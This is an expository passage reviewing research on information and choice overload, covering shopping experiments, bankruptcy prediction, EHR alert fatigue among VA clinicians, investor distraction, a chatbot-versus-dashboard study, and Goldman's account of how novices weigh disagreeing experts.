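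A filter for relevance cannot remove all overload. Bawden and Robinson define overload as trouble with information that is relevant and potentially useful, since people could ignore the rest. They quote a comment from 1986 that biomedicine had more than 20,000 journals, that a consultant in a single sub-speciality might need to read fifteen to twenty publications a month, and that many doctors had given up trying to keep up. Even a perfect filter would leave such a consultant with those fifteen or twenty publications. A doctor without time to read them would need someone to summarise them, and would have to trust the summary.

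Satisficing, take-the-best, an index and a search ranking all save effort by substituting something easy to see for something hard to judge. The sceptics' case depends on how reliably the first indicates the second. In the 100-cities example, recognition was right 80 percent of the time because newspapers write more about big cities than small ones. If it were right only 50 percent of the time, as it might be for brands that people know from advertisements, the person who recognises half of the options would score 52 percent, and the one who recognises them all would still score 60. The woman's rule about hospitals has the same weakness. If enough pill sellers learn to make their pages look like a hospital's, the validity of her best cue drops from 0.90 towards 0.50. She will stop reading just as early and feel no more overloaded, but she will pick the better of two pages only about half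 the time.

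## Do experiments show that more information makes decisions worse?

The first experiments to test overload on ordinary decisions were about shopping. In 1974 Jacoby and colleagues gave 192 housewives descriptions of between four and 16 brands, and varied how many facts came with each brand. Each woman had also described her ideal product, and the researchers scored her choice as correct if she picked the brand closest to it. They wrote that the results "tend to confirm" limits on how much information consumers can use effectively.

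The psychologist J. Edward Russo objected the same year that this kind of scoring was unfair to the larger displays. A shopper who picks at random finds the best of four brands 25 percent of the time, but the best of 16 only 6.25 percent of the time. Suppose that a shopper spots the best brand one time in three and otherwise guesses. Her score is

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 50 percent with four brands,

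1/3 + (2/3 × 1/16) = 37.5 percent with 16 brands.

Her skill is the same in both cases, but a researcher who looks only at the raw scores will conclude that the larger display overloaded her.

Counting hits also gives a shopper who picks the second-best brand the same zero as one who picks the worst. With many brands, the second best is often almost as good as the best. If the brands' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap between the two averages 0.20 among four brands but only 0.06 among 16.

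Critics also attacked the way Jacoby's team measured information load. The team multiplied the number of brands by the number of facts about each, so four brands with 16 facts each and 16 brands with four facts each both counted as 64 items. The critics argued that this product is not a meaningful quantity because an extra brand and an extra fact affect people differently, as Pilli and Mazzon (2016) explain in *Information overload, choice deferral, and moderating role of need for cognition*.

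In 1982 the marketing researcher Naresh Malhotra tested the number of options and the number of attributes separately. According to Pilli and Mazzon, he found that accuracy fell when the options rose from five to ten, or the attributes from ten to 15, and then stayed about level. The drop with more attributes is the stronger evidence, because adding facts about a fixed number of options doesn't lower the odds of guessing the best one. If the relationship were an inverted U, accuracy would have kept falling instead of levelling off. This pattern would make sense if people switched to a simpler rule once the display got too big, and that rule worked about equally well however much more was shown.

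In 1987, Keller and Staelin tried to separate the quantity of information from its quality, meaning how much the facts mattered to the person choosing. Robert Meyer and Eric Johnson argued in *Information Overload and the Nonrobustness of Linear Models* that this method could produce false signs of overload. A made-up example shows how fitting a curve of the wrong shape can do this. Suppose accuracy is 50, 80, 88 and 90 percent with one, two, three and four pages of facts, so it never falls. The best-fitting parabola gives 51, 78, 90 and 89 percent, which wrongly suggests that the fourth page lowers accuracy.

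Keller and Staelin (1989), in *Assessing Biases in Measuring Decision Effectiveness and Information Overload*, answered the criticism, but by then Jacoby himself had concluded that shoppers left to themselves seldom become overloaded. Later consumer researchers mostly studied whether people choose at all rather than how well they choose. In their own experiment, for example, Pilli and Mazzon varied the number of options and the number of attributes separately, at three levels each, and measured how often people put off the decision. They found signs of overload, but these differed between extra options and extra attributes, and depended on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Putting off a purchase isn't always a mistake, because the shopper may find something better later.

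### Accountants and failing firms

Accounting researchers could judge predictions by whether a firm went bankrupt, which is a firmer standard than a shopper's ideal brand. In the typical experiment, people receive financial indicators for a series of firms, such as profitability in the top third of the industry, and predict which firms failed. The experimenter varies the number of indicators. Russo's objection doesn't apply, because a random guess between "failed" and "survived" is equally likely to be right with four indicators or with twelve.

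Some of this research measured things other than accuracy. Chewning and Harrell (1990), in *The effect of information load on decision makers' cue utilization levels*, also looked at how many of the available cues people used to judge financial distress. Researchers usually infer this from a person's answers. If her predictions don't change when a firm's debt ratio does, she isn't using the debt ratio. Later writers cite this study and several older experiments for an optimum of about six to eight pieces of information, beyond which people take fewer pieces into account.

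The idea that people use less when they receive more goes back to a 1965 war game. Siegfried Streufert and Harold Schroder had groups plan the invasion of an island while messages arrived at different rates, and counted how many decisions built on earlier ones. According to Hartmann and Weißenberger (2023), in *Information overload research in accounting*, groups of abstract thinkers linked more decisions than groups of concrete thinkers, but both types of group linked the most at the same message rate. This gives some experimental support for the inverted U in how many decisions people link, but not in how good those decisions are.

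The best summary of the evidence on accuracy is *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality* (Hwang and Lin, 1999), which combined 31 experiments from 18 studies of bankruptcy prediction. Hwang and Lin separated diverse information from repeated information. In this literature, adding a firm's gross profit to its net sales makes the information more diverse, while adding another year of net sales repeats it. They found that more of either kind could make predictions less accurate.

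The harm from repetition is hard for the sceptics to explain, because another year of net sales ought to be easy to skip, and a person who skipped it would predict as well as before. The sceptics could reply that people in an experiment assume the experimenter gave them the figures for a purpose, and so try to use them. An accountant at work might feel less obliged to use them.

Hartmann and Weißenberger reviewed 57 accounting papers and came to a similar conclusion about accuracy. It tends to drop once the load passes some threshold, and people also take longer, feel more overloaded and agree less with one another. More time and more experience help. These conclusions are based largely on counting how many papers found a significant effect in each direction, which doesn't show how large the effects are.

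The accounting researcher Errol Iselin drew separate curves for relevant and irrelevant information. The curve for relevant information rises and then falls, because each new fact reduces uncertainty a little less than the last but still takes effort to process. Without that effort, the curve would level off instead of falling. The curve for irrelevant information falls from the first item, because even one useless fact takes some effort to discard.

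Most of the accounting experiments tested only relevant information, and only a handful of the papers looked at irrelevant data. In some of the experiments, people could reach the right answer only by taking in every cue, so the sceptics' objection to experiments that don't let people screen information applies to them too.

It is less clear whether people notice the decline. In *Decision Quality and Information Load* (1987), decisions got worse with more information while the people making them grew more confident. Chervany and Dickson found in 1974 that people given raw data in a production-planning exercise ran up higher costs than people given summaries, but trusted their decisions more. Most of the papers that Hartmann and Weißenberger reviewed, however, found no significant link between load and confidence. Even if confidence stays the same, people become more overconfident when their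 accuracy falls, and the review reports that confidence matches accuracy less well as load increases.

The feeling of overload is only loosely related to the amount of information. Graf and Antoni (2020), in *The relationship between information characteristics and information overload at the workplace*, pooled 24 studies of how overloaded people felt, but did not measure their decisions. The feeling had a correlation of 0.15 with the amount of information, which accounts for about 2 percent of the differences between people, and 0.26 with qualitative features of the information, or about 7 percent. So someone who complains of too much information may be bothered by something other than the amount.

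### Jam and chocolates

Choice overload became famous through a study that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. A tasting table in an upmarket Californian grocery offered shoppers either six or 24 exotic jams. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 60 percent of passers-by stopped at the larger display and 40 percent at the smaller one. Of those who stopped, 3 percent bought a jam after seeing 24 and 30 percent after seeing six. Overall, 12 of every 100 passers-by bought jam when the table held six, compared with fewer than two when it held 24.

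Idle browsers can't explain the gap, although the larger display drew more people and the extra ones may never have intended to buy. Even if 20 of the 60 who stopped at the large table were idle browsers, the other 40 made only 1.8 purchases between them, a rate of 4.5 percent.

The result also conflicts with a rule in standard theories of choice called regularity, under which adding options can't make a person more likely to choose an existing one. Buying nothing was an option at both tables, but the share of tasters who chose it rose from 70 percent at the table with fewer options to 97 percent at the table with more.

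Iyengar and Lepper followed this with an experiment on chocolates, which Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) describe in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* People who chose from 30 chocolates enjoyed choosing more than people who chose from six, but also found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they chose 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those who chose from six. As payment, 12 percent took a box of chocolates instead of money, compared with 48 percent of those who chose from six.

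Other researchers then had trouble getting the same results. Scheibehenne set up a jam table in an upmarket German supermarket and found no harm from the larger display. Greifeneder found no difference with exotic chocolates in a laboratory, and an attempt to reproduce the effect with jelly beans also failed. Researchers have suggested possible reasons, such as culture and small changes in procedure, but an effect that did not appear in a German supermarket isn't a safe basis for telling retailers to cut their stock. When retailers have cut it, sales have sometimes risen but have more often fallen or stayed the same.

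Scheibehenne and colleagues gathered every experiment they could find, which gave them 63 comparisons from 50 experiments. The 5,036 participants chose among options such as wine, pens, holidays, charities and dating partners. The small sets averaged seven options and the large ones 34. For each comparison, they calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups divided by the typical spread among individuals. A positive d meant choice overload, and a negative d meant people did better with more options.

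The average effect in the analysis was virtually zero. More than half of the manuscripts were unpublished, which makes the average less likely to be exaggerated, because journals prefer striking results. But individual results varied a lot, with some experiments finding strong overload and others a clear benefit from more choice.

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) analysed 99 observations of 7,202 people in *Choice overload* and reached a different conclusion. They identified four circumstances that determine whether a larger set of options does harm, and once they allowed for these, the overall effect was significant. The first is the complexity of the set, which is greater when, for example, no option clearly beats the others. The second is the difficulty of the task, which rises when time is short or each option has many attributes. The third is whether people know what they want,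 since a larger set does more harm when they don't. The fourth is their goal. A large set is harder for people who mean to buy than for people who are only browsing, and it is also harder for people who want to decide with little effort.

### How both meta-analyses can be right

The wide spread of results that Scheibehenne and colleagues found suggests that the average effect is zero because more choice hurts in some experiments and helps in others, rather than because it has no effect in any of them. They say that something about the experiments must explain the spread.

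This can happen in the earlier model, where examining n options gives a net result of n/(n+1) − cn and c is the effort each option takes. One person may have a high c because the options are unfamiliar, while another has a low one.

| Cost of examining each option | Net result with 6 options | Net result with 24 options | Effect of the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
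| 0.002 | 0.85 | 0.91 | +0.07 |

Suppose one person decides best with nine options and another with about 21. Both follow an inverted U, in which decisions improve as options are added up to that point and then get worse. An experiment comparing six options with 24 would find overload in the first person and the opposite in the second. A meta-analysis that averaged the two results would find almost no effect, while one that sorted people by familiarity would find a large effect in each direction.

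Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, turned this into a general argument. All the experiments in the recent meta-analyses compared just two set sizes, one small and one large, and two points can't reveal a curve. They distinguished two ways circumstances might change an inverted U. The curve might become steeper or flatter, for example flatter when a person is browsing and has less to gain or lose. Its peak might also move left or right, for example to the right when someone knows the products well and can look at more of them before it becomes tiresome. Using proofs and simulations, Zhang and Xu argued that the particular pattern of conflicting results in the literature could arise only if there is an inverted U and its peak moves a good deal.

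This is clever, but it infers a curve from experiments that did not measure one. Researchers who have tested many set sizes have not always found the expected curve. In 2022, for instance, Lindkvist and Luke tested charity lists of 16 different lengths and found that length had no significant effect on whether people gave.

Explaining an inconsistent effect by its circumstances is also risky, because a researcher with four broad circumstances to choose from can usually find one that accounts for a result after the fact. Scheibehenne and colleagues looked for conditions that reliably produce choice overload and found none. For example, unfamiliarity with the options seems to be necessary, but many people choose among unfamiliar options without ill effects.

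A plain average can also mislead, because many experimenters deliberately include a condition in which overload ought to disappear. In 2003, for example, Chernev compared people who had a clear idea of what they wanted with people who did not, and found that the first group were happier with larger sets. Averaging the two groups hides the difference the experiment was designed to test. The two teams have argued about how to read the evidence, in a comment by Chernev's team and a *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010)*. Neither average is much use for predicting how a particular person will respond to a particular shelf, but Chernev and colleagues' four circumstances are at least a start.

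### Donors and online shoppers

In a large recent experiment, people gave more to charity when they had more options. Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025, *Let Me Think About It*) gave each of 2,248 people £2.50 that they could keep or donate to real British charities. The average gift was £1.59. A longer list of charities raised it by about £0.04, and letting people split their money among several charities raised it by £0.23. A default charity, which should have helped anyone who found the list too much, did not change how much people gave.

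The £0.04 increase is under 3 percent, too small to suggest that donors had been badly deprived of choice, and Yeganloo and colleagues acknowledge that they had not registered this interpretation in advance. They measured generosity, and a larger donation isn't necessarily a better decision. Still, the experiment counts against the expectation that long lists put people off.

The charity experiment also raises a doubt about how researchers measure choice overload. Chernev and colleagues concluded that satisfaction, regret, putting off a choice and switching to another option are interchangeable measures of it. But in this experiment, a longer list tended to make people regret more, which indicates choice overload, and also made them more satisfied, which indicates the opposite.

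The kind of option may matter as much as the number. Yeganloo and colleagues contrast their results with a 2023 study of an Indonesian donation site by Hilmy and colleagues, in which people gave most when they saw three recipients, less with eight, and less again with ten. Those recipients were individual people, shown with photographs and life stories, and turning down nine of them is presumably less pleasant than skipping the names of nine organisations.

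By far the largest test was a 2020 field experiment on the Chinese retailer Alibaba's sites, described in UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*. Shoppers who had asked a seller about a product without buying it got an automatic message that showed the product again, alone or with one, two or three similar ones. More than 1.6 million people viewed these messages. Those who saw two products were the most likely to click and to buy, and purchases fell with three and four. The drop was larger for expensive goods and during the working week, and choice overload was less of a risk for clothes.

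Three products are too few to exhaust anyone's memory or time. About two-thirds of the drop came from people who never started a search, so most of any harm happened before there was much to compare. The researchers suggest that people anticipated regretting a wrong choice. It's also possible that a message with four products looks more like an advertisement. In either case, the experiment provides evidence about sales but little about decision quality, because someone who ignored the message may have made the better decision.

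### Easier choices that were no better

In *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested two filters meant to make it easier to choose from many options. Participants first rated all the posters used in the study on an 11-point scale, then chose posters from sets of 6, 12, 16 and 24. While participants chose, the researchers tracked their eye movements and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG).

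In the first experiment, 17 people chose from sets containing only posters they had rated highly, as if a good recommendation system had picked them, and from sets of posters they had rated poorly. In the second, 28 people first bookmarked their favourites, then chose from sets built around those bookmarks or from sets with similar ratings but no bookmarks.

Both filters saved time. People took 5.9 seconds with the attractive posters and 7.4 with the unattractive ones, and 5.5 seconds with bookmarks compared with 6.3 without. They also looked at a smaller share of the posters (69 percent compared with 81 in the first experiment, and 69 compared with 77 in the second), and the EEG suggested that they put less effort into each poster they looked at. But neither filter improved their choices as the sets grew. Seo and colleagues conclude that people used the filters to reduce their effort rather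 than to compare the posters more carefully.

The researchers measured how bad a choice was by subtracting the rating of the chosen poster from the rating of the best poster in the set. In the first experiment, this loss was larger for attractive sets than for unattractive ones. It also grew with the size of the attractive sets but hardly changed with the size of the unattractive ones. Taken at face value, this result means that a good recommendation system made people choose worse.

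There is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. The ratings within an attractive set were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.07 points compared with 0.41 in an unattractive set. The more the posters differ, the more a person can lose by picking the wrong one. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve and somebody picks a poster with their eyes shut. The average loss is then 1.27 standard deviations in a set of six and 1.95 in a set of 24, which in rating points comes to:

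| Posters in the set | Loss from a random pick, attractive set | Loss from a random pick, unattractive set |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.36 | 0.52 |
| 24 | 2.08 | 0.80 |

A random picker therefore does worse with the attractive posters, and the gap widens as the sets get bigger. Seo and colleagues found the same pattern, but a random picker produces it without any change in effort or skill. The participants surely chose better than at random, but anyone who always gets, say, 70 percent of the way from a random pick to the best one would produce the same pattern on a smaller scale.

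Seo and colleagues checked whether the spread of ratings explained how long people took and how much they looked at, and found almost no correlation with either. This supports their claim about effort but doesn't explain the measured loss. They could check whether the spread explains the loss by dividing each loss by the spread within its set. The spread is less likely to explain the results of the second experiment, because its two kinds of set had closely matched ratings.

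Even a real increase in loss doesn't mean that people ended up with worse posters. The best of 24 posters is usually better than the best of six, so a person can fall further short of it and still get one they like more. The researchers are scoring people against a target that changes with the number of options, which is the same kind of problem Russo found in 1974. The samples of 17 and 28 people are also small, even though each person made many choices under every condition. It is believable that people work less hard when a filter makes things easier, and both experiments found this, but the finding that attractive sets make them choose worse needs a better test.

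### When more does harm

Misuraca and colleagues reviewed 49 papers on what makes choice overload more or less likely. Time pressure is one of the better-supported conditions that make it more likely. People in a hurry look at less and are more likely to put off the decision, pick at random or regret their choice later. Overload also becomes more likely as the number of attributes goes up, since each one gives people something else to compare and another way their favourite may turn out to be worse.

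Adding attractive options made people less satisfied and less likely to decide, while adding unattractive ones did the opposite. This needn't contradict the earlier example, where worthless options did harm because nothing distinguished them from the good ones. An obviously poor option may make the good ones look better.

Anything that lets people tell options apart quickly seems to help. When people chose among six or 24 mobile phones, overload appeared only if the phones lacked brand names such as Apple or Samsung. Sorting a large set into categories also helped, and categories called A and B helped as much as those with meaningful names.

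Laboratory experiments probably make choice overload look more common than it is, because researchers have usually used products that people don't know well, such as exotic jams. Scheibehenne and colleagues explain that this is meant to stop participants from going straight to a favourite and ignoring the rest, but many people shop that way in an ordinary supermarket.

The woman with the bad back is in one of these ordinary situations at the pharmacy shelf. She wants plain paracetamol and can recognise it, so thirty packets are unlikely to trouble her much. Reading her eleven texts is more like the experiments. She has twenty minutes, she doesn't know the subject, and several of the pages look about equally good. They differ on more than one point, and some repeat each other, which was enough to make predictions worse in the bankruptcy experiments. If one page comes from her own hospital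 and names both of her drugs, it is clearly the best option, and the other ten should matter much less.

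## Does overload cause errors at work?

The doctor treating the woman with the bad back can't safely ignore a warning about her kidneys. When a blood test is abnormal, the clinic's electronic health record (EHR) sends the doctor an alert, and somebody has to act on it. Clinical work is therefore a harder test of the sceptics' view, because their evidence comes mostly from shoppers and readers who were free to skip information.

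### Missed test results

In 2010 the physician Hardeep Singh and colleagues surveyed primary care practitioners in the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system. According to I.M. Matters' *'Information overload' may cause missed EHR alerts* (2013), 2,590 people replied, about half of those invited. They reported a median of 63 alerts a day. Of those who replied, 69.6 percent said they received more alerts than they could manage effectively, and 29.8 percent said they had missed abnormal results in the past year, delaying a patient's care.

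Practitioners who said they had more alerts than they could manage had 2.2 times the odds of having missed a result. Given the survey's overall rates, that means roughly 34 percent of them had missed one, compared with 19 percent of the rest. But the number of alerts practitioners reported was not significantly linked to missed results.

One explanation is that the feeling is a better measure of overload than the count. Sixty-three alerts may swamp a doctor with back-to-back appointments and hardly trouble one with a free hour, so feeling swamped may reflect how far the work exceeds what the doctor can handle. In that case, fewer alerts or more time should prevent errors. Another explanation is that the error came before the feeling. A doctor who has missed a cancer result may blame the alerts afterwards, and cutting them might then change nothing. The survey can't separate these explanations.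 The doctors also estimated their own alert counts, which would make a real link between alerts and missed results harder to detect, and they could report only the missed results they later discovered.

Other answers linked missed results to the software and to staffing. The odds of having missed a result were about a third lower among practitioners who found the system easy to use, and nearly twice as high among those who worried about passing alerts to a covering colleague. In *87% of Physicians Say Quantity of EHR Alerts 'Excessive'* (Rice, 2013), Singh said the problem "wasn't a pure relationship with a number" and that only about 30 percent of providers got help fitting alerts into their working day.

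The VA's investigations of delayed diagnoses found several causes. In one case in *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a covering clinician received more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal result. Another clinician went through a batch of results at once, overlooked a positive stool test and never ordered the colonoscopy. In a third case, biopsy results went to a clinician on maternity leave, and nobody was covering for her. The clinician with 200 notifications was probably overloaded, although an extra colleague would have solved the problem. The biopsy results would have gone unread even if they had been the only message in the inbox. Investigators look only at cases that went wrong, so their findings can't be used to estimate how often a clinician gets through 200 notifications safely.

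### What clinicians did with their alerts

In 2010 and 2011, researchers sent 799 time-sensitive medication alerts to 75 primary care clinicians and tracked when they were opened using computer records, which don't depend on anyone's memory. The clinicians opened 47 percent of the alerts within 24 hours. When a clinician had more than 157 notifications in the inbox, the odds of opening an alert in that time were about a third of what they were with 42 or fewer. Actual load predicted delay in this study, but a full inbox may also be a sign that a clinician is slow to open anything.

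*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians in and around New York. They had received almost 1.3 million reminders, for example that a patient was due a vaccine. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder. They were also 10 percent less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year.

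A drop of 30 percent is large enough that adding reminders could reduce the number that clinicians act on. Suppose a clinician accepts a quarter of reminders when there are three per visit:

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Number accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 17.5% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.61 |

This is an inverted U that peaks at about three reminders, close to the median of 3.2 that these clinicians received. But the pattern comes from comparing clinicians with one another, and the cause could run the other way. If a doctor ignores a vaccine reminder, the system may show it again at the next visit, so ignoring reminders could lead to more reminders and more repeats.

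Other findings don't fit a simple overload explanation. Clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept reminders, although yearly totals are a poor measure of how rushed someone is, since a part-time doctor may see few patients in a year and still be rushed. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders from their launch to test whether clinicians respond less to an alert over time, and found no such decline.

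Ignoring an alert isn't necessarily a mistake. Clinicians in this group accepted fewer than 1 percent of alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and it's hard to believe that every rejection was an error. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55 percent of physicians admitted to dismissing alerts unread. When the researchers removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, prescribing did not change significantly. The sceptics can say that the doctors had already been filtering these alerts out, so removing them did no harm. But if the useless alerts had been crowding out important ones, removing them might have improved prescribing.

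A few badly designed alerts can account for much of the burden. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that 11 of one institution's 1,500 types of interruptive alert produced nearly half of all overrides. Clinicians overrode those 11 about 95 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the rest. Poor design is a cause of overload here, which suggests repairing the 11 alerts instead of asking doctors to cope better with all 1,500. Sometimes an additional alert would help. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted a message saying that all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend so much of the day wondering whether they are.

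Alerts also interrupt people, and even a few interruptions could cause mistakes. In *Workflow interruption and nurses’ mental workload in electronic health record tasks*, more interruption went with more errors and near errors, though the nurses could correct 68 percent of the errors themselves. Longer tasks leave more time for both interruptions and errors, so this link may overstate the harm. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments designed to detect harm from interruptions, none of which did. So interruptions may affect data entry more than diagnosis.

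### Cutting the notifications

In 2017 the VA tried to cut low-value notifications across its health system. Facilities reduced the number of notification types that clinicians could not switch off from a median of 15 to 10, and trained almost all of their primary care clinicians to manage the others.

*Changes in Electronic Notification Volume and Primary Care Provider Burnout* (2023) compared 138 facilities before and after the programme. The average number of daily notifications per clinician fell from 128 to 114. Notifications fell at about half of the facilities but rose at a fifth, perhaps because some had already cut their lists and had to add mandatory types back.

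The programme's evaluators estimated that it saved each clinician 1.5 hours a week, using earlier figures for how long a notification takes to process. They counted 12 fewer notifications per clinician each day, so the estimate implies that each one took a minute and a half. That seems long for low-value notices, some of which clinicians may already have been ignoring.

Burnout fell by about seven percentage points between 2016 and 2018, but it did not fall more at facilities where notifications dropped. In the seven facilities where notifications rose by more than 30 percent, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 61 percent to 46 percent. This counts against the idea that the number of notifications drives burnout, but the test may be weaker than it looks. The facilities with the biggest cuts had started with the most notifications (159 a day, falling to 83), and those with the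 biggest increases had started with the fewest (83, rising to 142). Chance would produce some of this pattern, because the VA counted notifications for only a sample of clinicians at each facility. If a facility's sample happens to have an unusually high count one year, its count will tend to be closer to average the next, even if nothing has changed.

Neither evaluation counted missed results or tracked patient outcomes, so it isn't known whether the programme prevented any errors. *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results* (Rajan, Sarvepalli and colleagues, 2024) examined missed follow-ups after the VA reorganised primary care into teams. For most of the cancer-related tests studied, the reorganisation was associated with fewer potential misses only in the short term. A lasting improvement would have been more likely if understaffing or poor organisation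 were the main cause of missed results, though a new team structure doesn't necessarily give staff more time.

The VA is also moving to a new record system. *Evaluation of Health Professions Trainee Experiences* reports that the VA halted the move in April 2023 because of concerns about safety, usability and reliability, and resumed it in April 2026.

### Investors on busy days

Stock markets give a cleaner measure of load, and later prices roughly show how well investors responded. When a company reports surprisingly high profits, its share price should jump at once. If it keeps rising for weeks, investors reacted too little at first.

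Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2009), in *Driven to Distraction*, measured load by the number of other firms that reported earnings on the same day. They compared the returns of firms with the best and worst surprises. The 2007 version of the work by Hirshleifer and colleagues gives these gaps between the top and bottom tenths:

| | Days with the fewest reports | Days with the most reports |
|---|---|---|
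| Gap around the announcement | 7.07% | 5.67% |
| Further gap over the next 60 days | 2.81% | 7.41% |

With the two rows added together, about 72 percent of the reaction came straight away on the quietest days, but only 43 percent on the busiest. Trading volume also responded less on busy days, and reports from unrelated industries were more distracting than those from the same industry.

Distraction explains the larger later reaction better than the possibility that reports released on busy days are less informative, because investors should react less to such reports both at first and later. Distraction may not be the whole explanation, though. If busy days only delayed the same reaction, the totals should be about equal, but they are 9.9 and 13.1 percent. The firms that report on busy days may also differ in other ways, although Hirshleifer and colleagues got similar results after allowing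 for firm size, number of analysts and several other factors.

Companies can also choose when to report, and might hide bad news among other announcements. *Unexpected distractions and investor attention to corporate announcements* (2021) avoids this problem by using breaking news that companies can't plan around, such as a mass shooting. It measures attention by trading volume and Google searches, and finds that such news distracted private investors from earnings reports. It did not distract institutions, which can divide the reading among their staff.

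News about some companies can increase attention to others. *Aggregate Market Attention around Earnings Announcements* found that when many companies report earnings, people generally trade less in companies that aren't reporting, but trade more in them if they are in the same industry as the reporting companies. Someone who has just read one airline's results may find it easier to think about another airline.

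The effect on prices may have mostly disappeared. Martineau found in *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift* that the slow drift in prices has been absent for large companies since 2006 and has more recently disappeared for the smallest ones. That isn't surprising, since traders could profit from the drift. In Hirshleifer and colleagues' data, a portfolio built to exploit it after busy days beat a standard benchmark by 1.64 percent a month. Individual investors may be as distracted as ever, but enough attentive traders can still correct the price, whereas a patient usually has no one else to catch a result the doctor misses.

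### A chatbot and a dashboard in the factory

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, tested whether an AI assistant reduces the burden. They gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts and filters, both using the same simulated factory data. Each manager did three tasks, each requiring more pieces of information than the last. The easiest was to find the day with the lowest consumption.

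| Task | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

The chatbot was clearly faster on the easy task, but the time differences on the other two tasks could be due to chance. It may also have been more accurate on the easy task, though the main analysis supports this and a supplementary one does not. On the hard task, neither tool was reliably more accurate.

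The managers also rated their mental workload, including effort and frustration. The chatbot group reported a lower workload on all three tasks, though the gap on the hard task was less than half as large as on the easy one. So on the hard task, the chatbot made the work feel easier but didn't improve the answers. Figliè and colleagues suggest that chatbot users had to remember and compare earlier replies, while a dashboard shows many figures at once. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a newer model might do more of the comparing itself.

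Accuracy fell with both tools, from 89 percent on the easy task to 49 percent on the hard one. The managers had the same data available throughout, but the harder tasks required them to use more of it. The experiment therefore shows that people make more mistakes when they have to combine more facts, but not that overload from unneeded facts causes mistakes. The hard task also always came last, so fatigue may have lowered its scores, or practice may have raised them.

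Despite the lighter workload, managers in the chatbot group were no more willing than the others to act on their tool's information without checking it. They were more willing to rely on the tool if they could first verify its information with another analytical tool.

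## How people judge search results and social media feeds

Like the factory managers, the woman with the bad back can check a machine answer against something else. She can open some of the pages below it. But if two of those pages disagree about ibuprofen, she has to decide which to believe, even though she knows little about the subject.

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other. Plato raised a version of this problem when he had Socrates ask whether a man could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Some philosophers hold that people are entitled to believe what they hear unless they have a reason not to. Goldman replies that this doesn't help when two experts disagree, because the listener can't believe both.

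He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use. A page of search results supplies some of them better than others:

| Kind of evidence | What a page of search results offers |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | A sentence or two from each page |
| Agreement among other experts | Several pages making the same claim, with no sign of who copied whom |
| Ratings by other experts, including credentials | The names of some institutions, and perhaps the ranking itself |
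| Interests and biases | Labels on paid advertisements |
| Track records | Almost nothing beyond what the searcher remembers |

Arguments are hard for a novice to use because they depend on claims only experts can check. The woman can't confirm how the two drugs affect the kidneys. But if one writer explains why the usual advice on ibuprofen doesn't suit people who take her tablet, and the other never mentions the tablet, she has some reason to prefer the first. Goldman accepts that answering a rival's points is an indirect sign of expertise, though he warns that a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are.

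Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of studies sponsored by non-profits, but in only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies.

### When agreement counts

Agreement looks like the easiest evidence to use, since the woman only has to count pages. Goldman shows why counting can mislead. Suppose that two writers, X and Y, both make a claim H. Their agreement should multiply the odds that H is true by

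[ P(X claims H | H true) / P(X claims H | H false) ] × [ P(Y claims H | X claims H, H true) / P(Y claims H | X claims H, H false) ].

If X makes the claim 80 percent of the time when it is true and 40 percent of the time when it is false, the first fraction is 2. If the woman began with even odds, she should put the odds at 2 to 1, or 67 percent, after reading X's page. If Y worked independently and is equally reliable, the second fraction is also 2, and her confidence should rise to 80 percent. With ten such writers, the odds would be more than 1,000 to 1.

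If the other nine copied X, they would have repeated the claim whether it was true or false, so each of their fractions is 1. She should stay at 67 percent after reading all ten pages. Even if Y repeats only 40 percent of what X writes, Y's agreement adds no support unless Y is more likely to repeat a true claim than a false one.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because some claims become easy to check later. Hardly anyone can now check a forecast of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. Patients can likewise see whether a treatment worked. This helps the woman less than it might seem to, because by tomorrow she'll know whether ibuprofen eased her back pain but not whether it strained her kidneys. A forum that gave her bad advice could therefore earn a good record with her.

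### Looks, names and position

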